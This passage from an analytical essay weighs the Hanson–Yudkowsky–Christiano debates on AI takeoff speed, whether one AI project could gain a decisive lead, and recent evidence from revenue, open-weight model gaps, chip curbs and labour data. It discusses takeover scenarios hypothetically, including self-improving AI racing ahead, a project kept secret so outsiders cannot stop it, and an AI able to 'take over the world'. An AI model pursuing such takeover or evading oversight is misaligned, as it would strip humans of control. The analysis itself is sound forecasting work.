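This weakens Hanson's test, though Yudkowsky still has no measurement of his own. The point about unchanging brains is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the next doubling time. But it has no bearing on who would get the gains, because minds that think a million times faster could work for one company or for thousands.

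### Copying, trade and leaks

Hanson argues that the gains would spread because leaders have had a smaller advantage in newer transitions than in older ones. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all others. Humans left chimpanzees behind because one species can't pick up another's genes. Farming and industry also displaced people, but the advantage was limited because outsiders could copy what the leaders did.

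He listed conditions that keep competitors close together. These include leaks, shared standards, and trade between firms, since a winner's gains then also enrich its suppliers. Other conditions push competitors apart, such as when past success provides the resources for future success, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how fast a competitor can turn its output into an input, so they mostly disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

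AI Impacts adds a reason to expect a narrow lead. Developers can copy an AI onto many machines as soon as it works, but this doesn't guarantee a sudden change, because the same is true of any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. According to AI Impacts, one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage only if the technology itself made a large jump.

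### Inside one system

Yudkowsky thought UberTool would fail because outsiders make most of the progress a company uses. He gave the same reason for why no company or country had come to dominate the world by using computers to build better computers. A project that does more of the work itself can speed up more of it and keep more of the gain.

A small lead might become a large one. Yudkowsky imagined research teams of simulated humans that think 10,000 times faster than people. For these teams, a 50-minute lead amounts to almost a year of research time. If the leading team uses that time to make itself faster, its lead grows before anyone else catches up. Yudkowsky did not expect this scenario, but he used it to show that races become less stable as projects depend less on outside suppliers.

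He also thought improvements would be hard to share. Two AIs that see the same apple will each form their own concept of it and store it in their own way. Even if they run the same code, neither can simply read the other's thoughts, and different designs make this much harder. In 2008 AI researchers hardly ever reused what another program had learned. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement to a rival.

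Secrecy would also help the leader. Hanson pointed out that if the AI's rise took two years and outsiders noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult, but it has been done before.

AIs could share improvements widely with each other and still leave humans behind. Yudkowsky compared humans to a country where nobody can invest or adopt new technology, because biological brains can't install an improved algorithm. This possibility makes Hanson's picture less reassuring, although people who own shares or land could profit from AI without understanding it, as long as the AI respected their property.

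Hanson answered that most technologies begin in many forms and then converge on a standard. Inventors who stick with unusual designs usually lose to groups that share their improvements. Academic researchers have little reason to make their programs compatible, but companies have more. He also doubted that an AI could go from unimportant to ruling the world in a week, which he estimated would take over twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or more than sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect all of that growth in a week. He said it might take years to push an AI to the critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach advanced nanotechnology.

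Hanson was right about standards, since most leading language models are now versions of the Transformer. Yudkowsky was right that developers can't easily transfer what one model has learned to a model of a different design. This matters less than he expected, because researchers can describe an improvement in a paper or a few hundred lines of code, and rivals can train it into their own models. But in Epoch AI's test, knowing a published method was not enough to match its results, so a leader can keep some advantage even after its main idea becomes public.

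### When algorithms are not for sale

An AI that can improve itself quickly will not necessarily do so alone. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that working alone has to be the fastest way to improve, not merely a fast one. In his model, an AI's intelligence rises with

X = S^α H^β

S is the quality of the AI's software, which it has to improve for itself. H is the hardware it buys with money it earns, and the exponents α and β set how much each contributes. The AI improves fastest if it spends a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software and the rest on earning money. If software and hardware contribute equally, the best split is to spend half its effort working for customers, whatever hardware costs.

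Even a self-improving AI would therefore trade a great deal. Whether its rivals can keep up depends on whether they can get its algorithms. If projects publish or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can assemble an AI as good as the best, so a single winner is unlikely. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader may at some point have a substantial advantage that rivals can't quickly overcome by spending more on hardware.

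AI companies publish some methods and hide others. Anthropic, for example, removed some details from METR's report. Hoffman's model also leaves out staff who change jobs and rivals who learn by studying a released model's answers.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano's position combines parts of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. In a 2018 essay he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He called this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means average growth of 19 per cent a year and is nearly four times as fast as the fastest doubling on his historical list.

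The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because growth doesn't have to be fast in all four years. If output grew by 3 per cent a year for three years and then by 83 per cent, it would have doubled in four years, and Christiano would be right even if it doubled again the year after. The test also concerns only the timing of growth, so it could be passed even if a single company owned most of the new output.

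He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. If a certain sum can buy an AI able to take over the world, an investor could have spent half as much six months earlier on one able to transform the economy. Like Yudkowsky, he expected feedback to make AI research faster and faster. Once AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, he thought the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

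Yudkowsky criticised the essay in September 2021 and then argued about it directly with Christiano. *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) records the exchange. Yudkowsky mainly expected that the economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He did not think a nearly complete technology usually brings a large share of the final benefit. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

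He also expected laws and institutions to hold back ordinary growth. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time while approval took months. Similarly, an AI that builds houses is no use where building them is illegal. He thought that only an AI powerful enough to get around such obstacles would have a large effect on output, and that such an AI could also end the world.

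Christiano replied that sudden leaps are most likely in fields where few people have invested much. DeepMind surprised everyone at Go because it put far more effort into the game than earlier programmers had. He did not think any company could do the same in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars looking for improvements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve steadily and to speed up programming a great deal before any takeover, but Yudkowsky thought his own view allowed this too. Christiano said he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept AI from ever doubling the speed of the whole field. He added that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

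Christiano and Yudkowsky differed more clearly about money. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI, and probably trillions in revenue, before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Very large revenues from AI that is still under human control would therefore be evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky's view would be supported if an overwhelmingly powerful AI appeared while revenues and growth were still ordinary, but that evidence would come too late to serve as a warning, so revenue is more useful to watch. If revenue kept tripling each year, as it has recently, an industry with $100 billion in revenue would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years.

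### Better models pay for more chips

Revenue also drives the economic loop, in which income from better models pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues apply this loop to both a whole economy and a single company.

The loop works differently at the two scales. One company can buy more chips without much affecting their price. If every company tries to buy more, the price rises until manufacturers can build more factories. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level loop is obviously running already, and that it could speed up AI even without much effect on the wider economy.

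The loop favours gradual change across the economy. Data centres take time to build, and a new model earns nothing until customers find uses for it. Much of the money goes to chip makers, power companies and construction workers, and competitors can buy the same chips. Hanson expected ties like these to spread the gains.

The same loop can widen a lead. Suppose a company has 20 per cent more computing power than its nearest rival, and both spend their revenue on chips. If revenue is proportional to computing power, the lead stays at 20 per cent. If customers strongly prefer the best model, so that revenue rises with the square of computing power, the lead grows to 44 per cent after one round and 107 per cent after two. If customers are content with a slightly worse model, so that revenue rises only with the square root of computing power, the lead shrinks to about 10 per cent after one round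 and 5 per cent after two.

Many customers seem content with a cheaper model. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), a congressional report named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Buyers of AI for research may be less willing to settle for a weaker model, since a slightly better one can save them months. Investors may also favour whichever company they expect to win.

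### How far behind are the followers?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers it learned in training. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also depends on the skill, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer delay for computer security.

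The leading companies are also close to one another. Aaronson reported that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture in theoretical computer science, which had been open since the late 1970s.

So far, the gains have spread roughly as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky could reply that he predicted a breakaway only after an AI could do AI theory on its own, and that no AI has yet invented a major training method without help. As Ord warned, a gap that stays constant in months can also be a growing gap in ability, because each month brings more progress than the one before.

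The comparison also covers only public models. Anthropic's unreleased models, for example, have continued the company's faster trend. If the best internal models are three months ahead of the public ones, the real distance to Kimi K3.1 Pro is six months. Outsiders can't measure the gap between internal and public models well, but it is the part of the evidence that fits Yudkowsky best, because he expected prototypes to be much more advanced than products.

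Unequal access to chips could widen the gap even if ideas keep leaking. American rules that took effect in November require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. In Hoffman's terms, Moonshot can copy much of S but still has to obtain H.

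### A fast technology in a slow economy

AI has so far had a much smaller effect on the economy than on AI research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 American layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Over the same boom, construction work linked to data centres rose to 319,000 jobs above its trend, which means that building AI has so far affected employment more than those layoffs have.

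Yudkowsky predicted slow adoption, but it is also consistent with Christiano's view at this stage, and with the possibility that AI improves mainly at narrow tasks such as coding and mathematics. Christiano's milestone for research is closer, but AI has not yet doubled the pace of the entire field. METR estimated a much smaller increase for all developers than for Anthropic, and AI caused only part of each increase.

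The shortest forecasts leave little time for his prediction about output to come true. If AI surpasses top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and output doubles within a year soon afterwards, the economy would first have to go from ordinary growth to about 80 per cent a year. In about two years, companies would have to build the data centres and customers would have to change how they work. If powerful AI instead takes several more years to affect production, as electricity and computers did, a four-year doubling could still come first.
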